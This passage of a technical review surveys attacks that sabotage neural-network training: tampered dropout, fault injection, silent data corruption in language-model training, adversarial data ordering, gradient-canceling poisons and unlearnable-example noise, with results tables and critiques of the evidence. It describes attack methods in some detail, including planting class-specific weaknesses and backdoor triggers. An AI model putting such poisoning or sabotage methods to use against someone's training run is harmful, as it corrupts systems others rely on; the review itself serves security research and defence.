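All three attacked networks did about as well as guessing, and their validation loss never fell from one epoch to the next. But the attack depends on a high dropout rate. At lower rates, accuracy recovered quickly on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it recovered only once the rate was down to 0.1.

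### Blocked gradients and hidden features

Yuan and colleagues introduce the min activation attack as a method of removing the strongest gradients. When they discuss the results, they argue that the largest activations carry most of the features that distinguish one class from another, and that the attack prevents the network from using them. The attack does both, because setting m to zero removes the unit from the prediction as well as from the update.

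At a dropout rate of 0.5, the attack seems to come close to creating a dead layer. In a freshly initialized ReLU network, about half of a layer's pre-activations are negative, so about half of its outputs are already zero. Dropping the largest half then removes nearly all the positive outputs. Little gradient passes back through the layer, so the earlier layers stay almost untrained. At test time, dropout is off and the network classifies images using those layers.

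By the same count, about a fifth of the outputs survive at a rate of 0.3 and about two fifths at 0.1, so gradients can flow again. This fits the quick recovery on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 result is harder to explain by blocked gradients alone, because the network did not recover at 0.3 even though some activations should have survived. Hidden features may account for this, or the remaining gradients may have been too weak to train a deep network in 20 epochs. The team did not measure the gradients. The paper also has no experiment that separates the two effects, for example by hiding the large activations in the forward pass but letting their gradients through in the backward pass.

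### Making one class fail

An attacker who can read the labels can damage the network's performance on a single class. In the *sample dropping* attack, the attacker drops every unit for every image of the target class, then drops units at random for the other images until the overall rate matches the set dropout rate. This works as long as the dropout rate is higher than the class's share of the data.

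The attack reduced the target class's recall, the share of its images that the network recognizes, to almost zero. Recall fell from 98.9% to 0.5% for the digit 0 in MNIST, from 84.5% to zero for planes in CIFAR-10 and from 80.2% to zero for apples in CIFAR-100. Overall accuracy fell by 9.4, 8.4 and 1.2 percentage points, roughly in line with the class's share of each dataset. When there are a hundred classes, a victim who looks only at overall accuracy could easily miss the attack.

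For images of the target class, the layers before the dropout get no gradient, and the layers after it receive only zeros. The output biases can still learn, so the network probably learns to associate an all-zero layer with that class. At test time, images of the class don't produce an all-zero layer, so the network assigns them to other classes.

On MNIST, the attacker has to drop nearly all of the units for each target image. When the team dropped only 90%, recall almost returned to normal. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, recall stayed below normal even when they dropped only 70%.

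The *neuron separation* attack has a subtler effect. The attacker sets aside 10% of the units in the dropout layer and drops them for almost every image. For a handful of images from the target class, the attacker drops all the other units instead. About six such images per training run were enough on CIFAR-10. The separated units get no gradient from any other image, so they learn to predict only the target class. At test time, they push every prediction towards that class.

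On CIFAR-100, this lowered the precision for apples, the share of images labelled "apple" that really are apples, from 81.7% to 47.1%. Recall rose from 80.2% to 98.0%, and overall accuracy was 61.2%, compared with 60.9% with normal dropout. The test set has 100 images per class, so the attacked network labelled about 208 images as apples. About 110 of those labels were wrong, which is more than half of them but only about 1% of the test set.

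These figures compare the best of five attacked runs with the average of five normal ones. Yuan and colleagues justify this by saying an attacker can train several times and keep the best result. A cloud provider could do that, but an attacker who has planted a corrupted library on the victim's machine gets only the runs the victim starts. The effect was smaller on easier datasets. Precision fell from 84.6% to 65.1% on CIFAR-10, where accuracy dropped by 1.5 points, but only from 97.9% to 95.6% on MNIST.

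On CIFAR-10, showing the separated units ten images in a single epoch lowered precision by about 20 points if that epoch fell in the first half of training, and by less if it came later. The attacker can also reverse the method and show the separated units every class except the target class. This lowered the target class's recall by as much as 50% with little change in overall accuracy.

The *blind neuron separation* attack does not require labels. Images of the same class tend to produce similar activations just before the output layer, so the attacker groups the images in a batch by similarity. Once a group has at least ten images, the attacker uses ten of them, once. The attacker cannot choose which class this affects. In eleven of twelve runs on CIFAR-10, each with the attack in a different epoch, the precision of the most common class in the group fell by between 3 and 47 points. In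 the other run, the network was biased towards a different class. The run with the largest fall in precision also had the lowest overall accuracy, 73.4% instead of the usual 82.8%, so the blind version is harder to hide when it works well.

Yuan and colleagues suspect that larger models are more vulnerable, because the attacks did more damage on CIFAR-100 than on MNIST. But they changed the network, the dataset and the length of training together, so their results can't show which mattered. They implemented the attacks by replacing the dropout code, although in principle controlling its random numbers would be enough. They propose signed or verifiable randomness as a defence. None of the four attacks works on a network that trains without dropout.

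### Hardware faults that leave a blind spot

An attacker could also use hardware faults to zero a layer for one class. A fault attack disturbs a chip while it is computing, for instance with a laser or a brief change in voltage, so that it skips an instruction or corrupts a value. *FooBaR* (Breier, Hou and colleagues, 2021) proposed using such faults during training to plant a weakness that the attacker can exploit later without further faults. The paper describes this as the first fault attack on the training phase.

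The attack by Breier and colleagues builds on earlier laser experiments with an 8-bit microcontroller. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) explains that those experiments made the chip skip a jump instruction in its ReLU code, which left the unit inactive whatever its input. Breier and colleagues simulated this effect only in software. They trained a network with hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 units on MNIST. For a randomly chosen half of the training images of one digit, they forced some or all of the first layer's outputs to zero.

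From those images, the later layers learn to associate zeros in the faulted units with a class such as the digit 8. From the other half, the network learns to recognize an 8 in the normal way, so it remains accurate. Sample dropping destroys recall because it leaves no intact images of the class.

To exploit the weakness, the attacker needs an image that switches off all the faulted units. For each of them, the image x must satisfy

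w · x + b ≤ 0

These are linear inequalities, which standard software can solve in five seconds to a minute for this network. The attacker has to know the weights and biases of the faulted units, but not those of the rest of the network. An all-black image would come close to satisfying the inequalities if the biases are small, but a defender could easily block it. The team therefore started from ordinary computer icons and let the software change each pixel by up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The results look like icons covered in noise.

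They trained 100 networks, one for each combination of ten target digits and ten shares of faulted units, and tried to make twelve such images for each network. Only 34 of the 1,200 sets of inequalities had no solution. When 25 or more units were faulted, a fifth of the layer, the networks gave between 60% and 100% of the images the attacker's chosen label, usually with high confidence. The attacked networks were between 96.9% and 98% accurate, compared with about 97.3% for a clean one.

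When faults make all 128 units in the layer output zero, even a clean network gives every affected image the same label, as with any dead layer. Faults during training then only determine which label that is.

On a small convolutional network, the team tested only the digit 8. With one of the five filters faulted, 8 of the 12 images worked, and with two faulted, all 12 did. With three or more, the inequalities had no solution, because neighbouring filter positions share pixels and place conflicting constraints on them. Accuracy stayed between 95% and 97%.

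This attack is hard to carry out physically because it requires so many faults. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, so faulting 25 units on half the images of one digit would take about 75,000 precisely timed faults per epoch. The laser attacks on microcontrollers needed 5 to 15 faults, according to Hommes and colleagues, and became less effective as networks grew. Breier and colleagues acknowledge that training usually takes place on servers with restricted physical access, and that an attacker could produce the same effect in software. Further training without faults also removes the weakness because it changes the weights that the attacker's images depend on.

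Physical fault attacks still focus on networks that have already been trained. Hommes and colleagues' survey of them lists work on inference, when a network is in use. Their own attack reverses the order of the 2021 attack by planting a backdoor during training by ordinary means, then triggering it on a microcontroller with an electromagnetic pulse or a voltage glitch. *GPUHammer* (2025) brings faults a little closer to the machines used for training. It describes the first Rowhammer attack on NVIDIA graphics processors, in which software accesses memory in a pattern that flips nearby bits. The attack lowered the accuracy of models by up to 80%, but by corrupting stored data rather than by skipping ReLU instructions during training. An attacker who only wants a run to fail has simpler options, such as cutting the power, as *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) points out.

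### Accidental faults in language model training

The best evidence on how faults affect large language model training comes from accidents and simulations of them. Chips sometimes produce wrong results without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained models on faulty machines that a cloud provider had taken out of service. Most gradient errors were small, but the models still ended with different weights and sometimes had spikes in their loss.

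In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits in the matrix multiplications of language models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters and found two ways a fault can block gradients. Faults in the forward pass usually did little harm, but faults in the backward pass could make gradients enormous.

The first way involves gradient clipping, a common safeguard against oversized updates. The software computes the norm of the gradient, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the norm exceeds a threshold τ, the software multiplies every entry by τ/norm. If a fault makes the norm infinite, this factor is zero, which sets every gradient in the model to zero for that step. The optimizer then updates the weights using only stored information from earlier gradients.

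This can happen even when every entry is finite. The largest number in common 32-bit arithmetic is about 3.4 × 10^38, so squaring anything above about 1.8 × 10^19 gives infinity. When many machines train a model together, they combine their gradients before each update, so one faulty machine could cancel a step for all of them. Altenbernd and colleagues describe this risk but tested only a single graphics processor.

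The second way occurs when clipping is off, and the damage is permanent. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square. It updates the weight by

learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant. If one corrupted gradient makes v infinite, the update is zero. The average can never come down again, because any fraction of infinity is still infinite. In one of their runs, a single corrupted gradient stalled training this way. All the units may be live and later gradients may be normal, but the optimizer no longer uses them, and a higher learning rate would not help.

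Faults that shrink gradients are much less harmful than faults that enlarge them. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains this using the bfloat16 number format, which stores the size of a number mainly in eight exponent bits. Flipping exponent bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^(2^j), and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides it by the same factor. Small gradients have more zeros among these bits, so a random flip tends to enlarge them. If a flip shrinks a gradient, that entry only contributes less to one update. An attacker who wanted to block gradients through faults would therefore achieve more by creating one very large value than by erasing many small ones.

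No one appears to have published a case of someone doing this deliberately. It would not require special equipment, because a person who can alter the gradients on one machine could write in the huge value directly. But it would be easy to see, because training software often records the gradient norm, and the detector that Altenbernd and colleagues propose flags any norm that is not finite. An infinite norm every few days could still be mistaken for a hardware fault, though one at every step could not. The same paper cites reports of disruptions every week or two while Google was training its Gemini models, and of six incidents in a 54-day run at Meta.

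## Choosing the order or content of training data to kill units

An attacker who cannot alter the weights, settings or machines may still control the training data. Even the order of unaltered examples affects what a network learns, because each update changes the weights used to compute the next gradient.

Suppose a model predicts w · x with a single weight w, which starts at 0. Example A has input 1 and target 1, and example B has input 2 and target 0. Under the loss ½(wx − t)², the gradient is w − 1 for A and 4w for B. With a learning rate of 0.1, training on A and then B moves the weight from 0 to 0.1, then back to 0.06. Training on B and then A leaves it at 0, then moves it to 0.1.

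Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, wrote this effect out for a whole epoch of N batches with learning rate η:

final weights = initial weights − η · (sum of all g_j) + η² · (sum of H_j · g_k over all pairs with k before j) + terms in higher powers of η

Here g_j is the gradient of batch j at the initial weights, and H_j is its Hessian, the matrix that describes how this gradient changes with the weights. The first sum is the same in any order, so an attacker who reorders the batches can change only the later terms. In the example, training on A before B adds 0.1² × 4 × (−1) = −0.04, which is the whole difference between the two results.

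### Attacks that change only the order

The attacker in this work sits between the stored data and the training program, such as in the operating system, the disk or the data-loading software. Prabhu and colleagues say an attacker could also change the order by compromising the random number generator. The attacker doesn't need to see the victim's model. During the first epoch, the attacker records the data and trains a smaller surrogate model on the same batches. The attacker then ranks the data by the surrogate's loss and supplies it in a harmful order, such as lowest loss first or alternating between the two ends of the ranking. The loss takes less computation than the gradient and can stand in for it because badly predicted examples tend to have large gradients.

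Reordering changes the order of whole batches but not their contents. Reshuffling regroups individual examples, so one batch may contain only easy images and another only hard ones. Replacement also lets the attacker repeat some examples and omit others. Shumailov and colleagues used replacement mainly to plant backdoors, choosing ordinary images whose combined gradient resembled that of images with a hidden trigger.

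The table gives test accuracy at a batch size of 32, with the range across four harmful orders. AG News is a collection of news articles labeled by topic.

| Data and network | Random order | Reordered batches | Reshuffled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| AG News, small text classifier | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

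These figures are for the checkpoint with the best test loss. According to Shumailov and colleagues, the image classifiers attacked by reshuffling did best in the first epoch, before the attack started, and then their accuracy stayed close to random guessing.

Reshuffling examples does more damage than reordering whole batches because averaging makes batches similar. The mean gradient of 32 randomly chosen examples varies about 5.7 times less than the gradient of a single example, so the attacker gains little by reordering such batches.

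Much of the damage from reordering in the table also seems likely to have come from reused image crops rather than from the order of the data. In these runs, the attacker kept replaying the batches recorded in the first epoch, including their random crops and rotations. When the attacker drew fresh batches every epoch, reordering lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points, compared with 10 to 15 points when it replayed old ones. Fresh batches change both the grouping of the images and the crops, and the team did not test these separately. But a network that sees the same crops every time overfits more easily, and the reordered networks did reach over 99% accuracy on their training data. The text classifier, whose data has no crops, lost almost no accuracy from reordering. Reused crops cannot explain the damage from reshuffling, which still kept CIFAR-10 accuracy below 36%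 with fresh batches.

A brief attack can have a lasting effect. When the attacker reordered the batches only in the tenth epoch, a ResNet-18 was still about 3 points worse at epoch 100.

These failures don't require dead units. Shumailov and colleagues produced the same kind of failure in a linear regression with two parameters, which kept circling the best solution without reaching it. On CIFAR-100, the reshuffled networks in the table fitted at least 96% of their training data, which a network with a dead layer could not do. Their gradients were large enough to learn from but led to a poor solution.

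Control over order also has limits. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) concludes that an attacker is unlikely to be able to steer training towards a particular set of weights by reordering the data. *Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (2022) derives convergence rates for two optimization methods when an adversary shuffles the data, so both still converge under its assumptions.

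*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) reports the most extreme recent result. LeDoux trained networks on arithmetic modulo 9,973 using 0.3% of the possible inputs. Two fixed orders led to 99.5% test accuracy, and an adversarial order prevented learning entirely. But random shuffling reached only 0.30% after 5,000 epochs, so the experiment is weak evidence that a bad order can ruin a task the network would otherwise learn, though it is good evidence that order can help.

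### An order chosen to lower a layer's weights

The order of training examples can determine whether a ReLU unit dies. Suppose a unit has a weight of 0.5 and no bias, the learning rate is 0.5, and two examples both have input 1, with targets −1 and 3. If the example with target −1 comes first, the weight falls to −0.25. The unit is then off for every positive input, so the other example can't change its weight. If the example with target 3 comes first, the weight rises to 1.75 and then falls to 0.375, so the unit stays live.

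Li and colleagues tried to find harmful sequences like this for a whole layer. Their attacker needs the victim's initial weights and starts with a pool of 5,000 MNIST images. To test each unused image, the attacker restores the initial weights, trains on the images already chosen and then on the candidate, and adds up all the weights in the target layer. The candidate that gives the lowest sum becomes the next image in the sequence. The chosen images go at the start of the training data, followed by all the others.

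This takes a lot of computation, because the attacker replays the whole sequence for every candidate. A sequence of 100 images takes about 25 million single-image updates, about the same number as 415 passes through MNIST. An attacker who saved the weights and the optimizer's state after each choice and continued from there would need only about half a million updates. The search that Li and colleagues describe on a conference poster does continue from the updated weights.

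The victim was a fully connected network that trained for five epochs.

| Images placed in order | Accuracy after 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | After 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.96% | 95.45% | 95.93% |
| 20 | 93.02% | 94.77% | 95.39% |
| 50 | 92.73% | 94.20% | 95.67% |
| 75 | 91.95% | 93.77% | 95.27% |
| 100 | 92.06% | 93.82% | 95.04% |

Ordering 100 of the 60,000 images therefore lowered test accuracy by 0.89 percentage points, which is 89 more errors on 10,000 test images. Each row is a single run with a fixed random seed, and the network with 50 ordered images was more accurate than the one with 20. Even a harmless change to the order of the data would shift the final accuracy a little. Li and colleagues don't report repeated runs with random sequences at the start, which would show how large that shift is.

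The search may also be a poor model of training. It updates the weights after every image, while networks usually train in batches. The paper gives no batch size, but with a common size of 64, the 100 images would fill fewer than two of the 938 batches in an epoch. Their order within a batch would make no difference, because the software averages the gradients.

The weight sum is only a proxy for dead units. Suppose a layer has two units, each with two non-negative inputs and no bias. If one unit has weights of −1 and −1 and the other has weights of 1 and 1, the sum is 0 and the first unit is dead. If both units have weights of 1 and −1, the sum is again 0, but both are live whenever the first input is larger than the second. The sum also ignores biases. If the victim centres the pixels around zero, the black background becomes negative, so lowering the weights on background pixels would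 raise the pre-activation.

### Poisoned images made from a damaged network

Li and colleagues designed their two poisoning attacks for a contributor who can add training images but can't control their order. The victim randomly initializes the weights and shuffles all the data.

The attacker first damages a local copy of the network, either by training it on the 75-image sequence or by rearranging its weights with the soft knockout. The attacker then computes the gradient that one digit class produces in this damaged network, and searches for a synthetic image that produces a similar one. The search uses gradient inversion, a technique that other researchers developed to recover private images from shared gradients. It minimizes

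1 − cos(gradient of the synthetic image, reference gradient) + λ · R(synthetic image)

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction, whatever their sizes. R is a penalty that favours natural-looking images, and λ sets its strength. The attacker makes 200 images this way, labels each with the chosen digit, and adds them to the training set, increasing its size by 0.33%.

It isn't obvious why these images should harm a healthy network. The reference gradient appears to come from real images of the digit, so a perfect inversion would return ordinary, correctly labelled digits. Any harm must come from differences between the synthetic images and real ones. Damage to the network could increase these differences, because dead units contribute nothing to the gradient, so more images match it. If a whole layer is dead, only the final bias has a gradient, and every image with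 the same label matches perfectly. But Li and colleagues report no comparison with images inverted from an undamaged network, or with 200 images of plain noise, so they can't show that the damage matters.

Accuracy fell much more than it did with ordering. With images from the network trained on the ordered sequence, nine of the ten single-digit attacks left accuracy at about 86–88% after five epochs, compared with about 96% without an attack. The tenth, which used images labelled 9, had almost no effect. With images from the soft knockout, eight of the ten attacks ended at around 87%. The network with poisons labelled 6 stayed at 86–87% for four epochs, then rose to 94–95% in the fifth, and the one with poisons labelled 9 also recovered.

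Adding more poisoned images did less harm. When the attacker added 200 images per digit, 2,000 in total, accuracy started low but returned to roughly the clean level after three epochs with the ordered-sequence images and after four or five with the soft knockout images.

### A single lost digit would look the same

Li and colleagues present these results as attacks that exploit dying ReLU units, but neither the paper nor the poster contains a count of dead units. One pass through MNIST would show which units never switch on. Without that count, the evidence shows that accuracy fell in these runs, but not that units died.

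The size of the loss suggests another explanation, that most of the poisoned networks failed completely on one digit. Each digit makes up between 9% and 11% of the MNIST test set, so a network that normally scores 96% would score about 85–87% if it failed on one digit, close to the level at which most of the poisoned networks stopped. This is an inference from the overall figures, because Li and colleagues do not report accuracy for each digit. In the earlier attack on dropout, Yuan and colleagues made a network fail on the digit 0, and its overall accuracy fell by 9.4 points.

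Other details fit this reading. If a network suddenly learned a missing digit, its accuracy would jump by about ten points within an epoch, much like that of the network with poisons labelled 6. If the poisoned images biased the network towards or against one label, adding equal numbers for all ten labels might cancel most of the bias, which would explain why 2,000 poisons did less lasting damage than 200. Dead units could still cause the loss of a digit, for instance if the network needed a few particular units to recognize it, but that would be a much narrower failure than a network that can no longer learn.

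Chance may also have affected the results. If the fixed seed determined both the initial weights and the shuffling, all the single-digit runs started from the same weights and used the real images in the same order, since each had 60,200 images. The clean run, with 60,000 images, and the run with all ten labels, with 62,000, would have had different orders. An unlucky order could then have affected all the single-digit runs, so ten similar results would be weaker evidence than ten independent ones. The content of the poisons must still have made some difference, because the images labelled 9 had a different effect from the rest. Repeating the runs with several seeds and adding a control with 200 harmless images would settle much of this.

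Li and colleagues acknowledge that they ran each condition once, on one small network and one dataset, and that a loss after five epochs may not be permanent. Their code is public, so others could add the missing counts with little effort.

### A single unit with a hostile target

There is firmer theoretical support for the idea that training data can stop a ReLU unit from learning. Farias and Jozefiak (2024), in *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning*, analysed one unit with weights w that tries to imitate another unit with weights v. The loss is the average squared difference between their outputs:

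L(w) = average of (ReLU(w · x) − ReLU(v · x))²

The input x consists of d independent, normally distributed numbers and a constant 1, so the last weight acts as a bias. An adversary picks the target after seeing the unit's random initial weights, whereas in most earlier work on this problem the target is fixed before those weights are drawn.

The adversary's best move is to choose a target that reverses the unit. Suppose the unit has one input, x, and starts as ReLU(x), and the adversary chooses ReLU(−x − 0.5) as the target. The unit is on when x is positive, but the correct output there is always zero, so the gradient can only reduce the unit's output. The target is positive when x is below −0.5, where the unit is off and doesn't get the gradient it needs to learn the target.

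Farias and Jozefiak proved that this trap holds at every later step of gradient descent. The unit's loss never falls below that of a unit that always outputs zero. The proof requires a starting bias of zero or below, a target bias lower than the negative of that starting bias, and a step size under 1/(2(d + 1)). It shows that no update makes the unit's active region overlap with the target's. Moderate L2 regularization (weight decay) doesn't free the unit either.

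In the proof's example, the unit starts out active for half of all inputs and has an ordinary non-zero gradient, so checking only for dead units or zero gradients would miss the problem. Farias and Jozefiak also proved that redrawing the weights of an almost inactive unit solves the problem, but their proof assumes that the adversary keeps the same target after the redraw.

An adversary who chooses the target is stronger than one who reorders images, because they decide what the unit should learn. In practice, they would need control over the labels or the task. The proof also covers only a single unit. In a layer of hundreds of units with random initial weights, some would probably be on where the target is positive and could learn it.

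Whole networks can still lose the ability to learn when their task keeps changing. Farias and Jozefiak trained a network on 1,200 MNIST images for 100 successive tasks, with new random labels for each task and 400 epochs per task. Without countermeasures, its average accuracy over the last ten tasks was about 11%, barely above guessing, even though it only had to memorize its training images. Resetting inactive units raised accuracy to at least 97%. Although L2 regularization fails in the single-unit proof, here it raised accuracy to 80% with plain gradient descent and 95% with Adam.

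Farias and Jozefiak also counted inactive units in small language models trained on 500 successive tasks, each using Shakespeare's text with the vocabulary scrambled differently. In a model with roughly 0.3 million weights outside its embeddings, an average of 32.9% of the units were inactive at each step, even with L2 regularization. In a model one-sixteenth that size, the share was 0.06%. They treat inactive units as a correlate of the lost ability to learn, and the exact cause remains unclear. An attacker using labels to produce this effect would need far more control than the contributor of 200 images has, because the MNIST experiment took 40,000 epochs and changed the labels of every image a hundred times.

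## Poisoned data that makes the total gradient vanish

An attacker can also stall training while every unit is live, by adding poisons whose gradients cancel those of the clean data at a point where the network performs badly. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, call this gradient canceling. The attacker first picks a set of weights that classifies badly, then looks for poisons that satisfy

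g_clean + ε · g_poison = 0

Here g_clean and g_poison are the average gradients of the clean data and the poisons at the chosen weights, and ε is the ratio of poisons to clean examples. With three poisons per hundred clean examples, the average poison gradient must be 33 times as large as the average clean gradient and point in the opposite direction.

The gradients are ordinary until training reaches the chosen weights. There, individual examples still have gradients, but they sum to zero, so the total gradient no longer moves the weights. Poisons designed to produce dead units are instead meant to remove the gradient of every example.

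### How much poison it takes

Suppose a classifier has one weight w and assigns an input x to class +1 if w · x is positive and to class −1 if it is negative. The loss is log(1 + e^(−y·w·x)), where y is the label. Every clean example has x = 1 and y = +1, so any positive weight classifies every clean example correctly. The attacker wants w = −1, which misclassifies them.

At w = −1, each clean example has a gradient of −1/(1 + e^−1), or about −0.73, so the next update would raise the weight. To prevent this, the attacker needs poisons with positive gradients. A poison with input x and label +1 has the gradient −x/(1 + e^−x), which peaks at about 0.28 when x is −1.28. An input closer to zero gives a smaller gradient because the gradient is multiplied by the input. An input further from zero also gives a smaller gradient because it already fits the bad weight so well that little loss remains.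 Changing the label doesn't raise this maximum, so the attacker needs about 2.6 poisons for every clean example. The loss has only one minimum, so training would then end at w = −1 wherever it started.

For any linear classifier with two classes and this loss, the minimum share of poison is

τ = (w · g_clean) / 0.28

or zero if this is negative. Below τ, no set of poisons can make the chosen weights a resting point, however cleverly the attacker designs them. Regression with squared error has no such minimum, because a single poison with an extreme target can have an arbitrarily large gradient.

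A less confident target requires fewer poisons. In the example, w = −0.1 also misclassifies every clean example, but it lets the attacker use an input of −12.8, whose gradient is about 2.8, so the attack needs only 0.19 poisons per clean example. If inputs have to stay between −1 and 1, as scaled pixel values do, the attack needs 1.1 poisons per clean example.

For neural networks, the same calculation on the last layer gives a condition that the attacker must meet, but meeting it may not be enough. Even when the total gradient at the chosen weights is zero, training from a random start may converge to different weights.

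### What gradient canceling did to accuracy

Lu, Kamath and Yu got their bad weights from an existing method that directly alters a trained network's weights. They then adjusted the pixels, but not the labels, of randomly chosen clean images to shrink the total gradient at those weights. Finally, they trained a new network from scratch on the clean and poisoned images together. The table gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

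| Data and model | Clean accuracy | 3% poison | 10% poison | 100% poison | Poison at τ (share) | Weights overwritten directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 69.66 (115%) | 70.87 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.04% | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 | 19.05 (248%) | 20.03 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 99.13% | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 23.77 (98%) | 24.78 |
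| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 19.98 (129%) | 21.69 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.65% | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 22.79 (108%) | 24.77 |

With enough poisoned data, the attack does almost as much damage as overwriting the weights. The two earlier attacks in the comparison lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by only about 6 points at 3% poison. Dead units can't explain the result for the fully connected network, because it used leaky ReLU, whose slope is 0.2 for negative inputs.

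The values of τ in the table use the two-class constant of 0.28, which predicted the outcomes better than the constant for the actual number of classes. The proven minimum is about four times lower for ten classes and eleven times lower for TinyImageNet. At 3%, there are probably too few poisons to cancel the gradient fully, so those networks presumably ended up between good weights and the attacker's target.

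In the main results, poisoned images can also have pixel values outside the range of the clean images, which a simple check would catch. Clipping the MNIST poisons to the normal range reduced the loss at 10% poison from 63.83 to 26.77 points for logistic regression and from 20.10 to 12.50 points for the convolutional network. Halving the target weights helped the attacker, as in the one-weight example, and raised the loss for logistic regression at 3% poison from 22.97 to 44.11 points.

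Defenders can also look for the large gradients that a small share of poison requires. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) predicts that attacks of this kind will generally show the same pattern, with poison gradients that oppose the clean ones and are much larger. The Sever defence, which removes the examples whose gradients stand out most, reduced the convolutional network's loss at 3% poison from 9.55 to 5.55 points. It helped less against clipped poisons, reducing the loss from 5.87 to 4.36 points.

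Another defence splits the training data into 1,200 parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote. With 0.8% poison, it reduced the convolutional network's drop in accuracy by about 1.1 points. But splitting the data lowered accuracy by 3.6 points even on clean data, so the victim would have done better without the defence.

The attacker needs to know the architecture and the clean training data. There appears to be no direct follow-up from 2025 or 2026, and no test on a large language model.

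### Images that leave nothing to learn

If someone can alter every training image, there is no clean gradient left to cancel. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, add faint noise to each image that drives its loss towards zero. They choose the noise δ and the weights θ of a stand-in network f together, and both minimize the same loss L:

min over θ of the average of [min over δ of L(f(x + δ), y)]

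The noise changes each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, a difference people generally can't see. The procedure trains the stand-in network for a few steps, adjusts the noise on every image to lower the loss, and repeats this until the network makes almost no errors on the noisy images.

A low loss means a small gradient, because every gradient for an example is proportional to the error in the prediction. If a classifier with ten classes gives the correct one a probability of 0.1, the error for that class is −0.9. If the noise raises the probability to 0.99, the error is −0.01, so the signal from that output is ninety times weaker. Training on the picture then does almost nothing to teach the network what the bird or ship in it looks like.

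Huang and colleagues made the noise with a ResNet-18 and then trained new networks on the noisy images. They tried two kinds of noise, a separate pattern for each image and one pattern shared by all images in a class.

| Data, all with ResNet-18 | Clean images | Separate noise | Clean images | Class pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.77% | 19.93% | 94.95% | 16.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.96% | 14.81% | 70.50% | 3.95% |
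| ImageNet, 100 classes | 60.42% | 12.20% | 76.52% | 2.70% |

The same noise also worked on other architectures, but it is a poor way to sabotage someone else's model because it has to cover nearly all the data. With noise on 80% of the CIFAR-10 images, the network still reached 86.85% accuracy, slightly more than the 84.30% it reached when trained on the clean 20% alone.

The method is meant for people who want to keep their own data out of other people's models. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) mentions a company that collected more than three billion face images without consent to build a commercial recognition system. Someone who adds noise to their photographs before posting them is blocking gradients, but may well have more right to decide how the photographs are used than the company training on them. For this reason, papers on the subject often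 call the noise the defence and its removal the attack.

Huang and colleagues added noise to the images of 50 of the 10,575 people in a face recognition training set. The trained system recognized clean photographs of those 50 only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. The noise protected them less when the system only had to judge whether two photographs showed the same person, because the system had learned how to compare faces from images of the other 10,525 people and could apply this to the 50.

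### Starved of gradients or misled by a shortcut?

Small gradients can't be the whole explanation. The noise lowers the loss only once a network has learned to respond to it, so a freshly initialized network starts with a high loss and ordinary gradients. It has to learn something before those gradients can shrink.

Yu and colleagues argue that the network learns the noise. They trained a simple linear classifier to predict the label from the noise alone. It was right for 91.5% to 100% of the training examples, depending on the type of noise, but for only 49.9% when it had to use the clean images. The noise is thus an easy shortcut to the label, but useless at test time because new images don't contain it. The team also made easily separable noise directly, without minimizing any loss, and found it as effective as the optimized kinds. For ImageNet this took seconds instead of dozens of hours.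 *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) builds on this idea and makes unlearnable data using only linear classifiers.

Noise designed to raise a trained network's loss also works, and in some comparisons it works better than noise that lowers the loss. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the noise must lower the loss.

In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) tested whether the networks' earlier layers had learned to recognize real features. They trained a ResNet-18 on noisy CIFAR-10 images, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on 5,000 clean images. If the earlier layers had learned real features, accuracy should recover. An untrained network given the same last-layer training reached 35.97%. The table shows the best result from any point in training. The test accuracies before retraining come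 from separate runs by Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*.

| Noise on each image | Linear classifier's fit to the noise | Test accuracy | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-minimizing | 100% | 24.17% | 39.56% |
| Loss-maximizing | 100% | 11.21% | 69.99% |
| Autoregressive | 39.58% | 17.41% | 58.73% |

The earlier layers learned almost nothing useful from data with loss-minimizing noise, as expected if their gradients vanished early. With loss-maximizing noise, they kept improving throughout training even though test accuracy stayed low, so useful gradients must have reached them. The low test accuracy in that case was largely due to how the last layer used the features.

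Autoregressive noise, in which a fixed rule sets each pixel's value from its neighbours, contradicts the simplest version of the shortcut theory. The noise is harder for a linear classifier to fit than clean images, on which the classifier reached 53.88% accuracy in the same test, but it still ruins a deep network. A shortcut therefore needn't be linear, though it may be a pattern that convolutional layers pick up easily.

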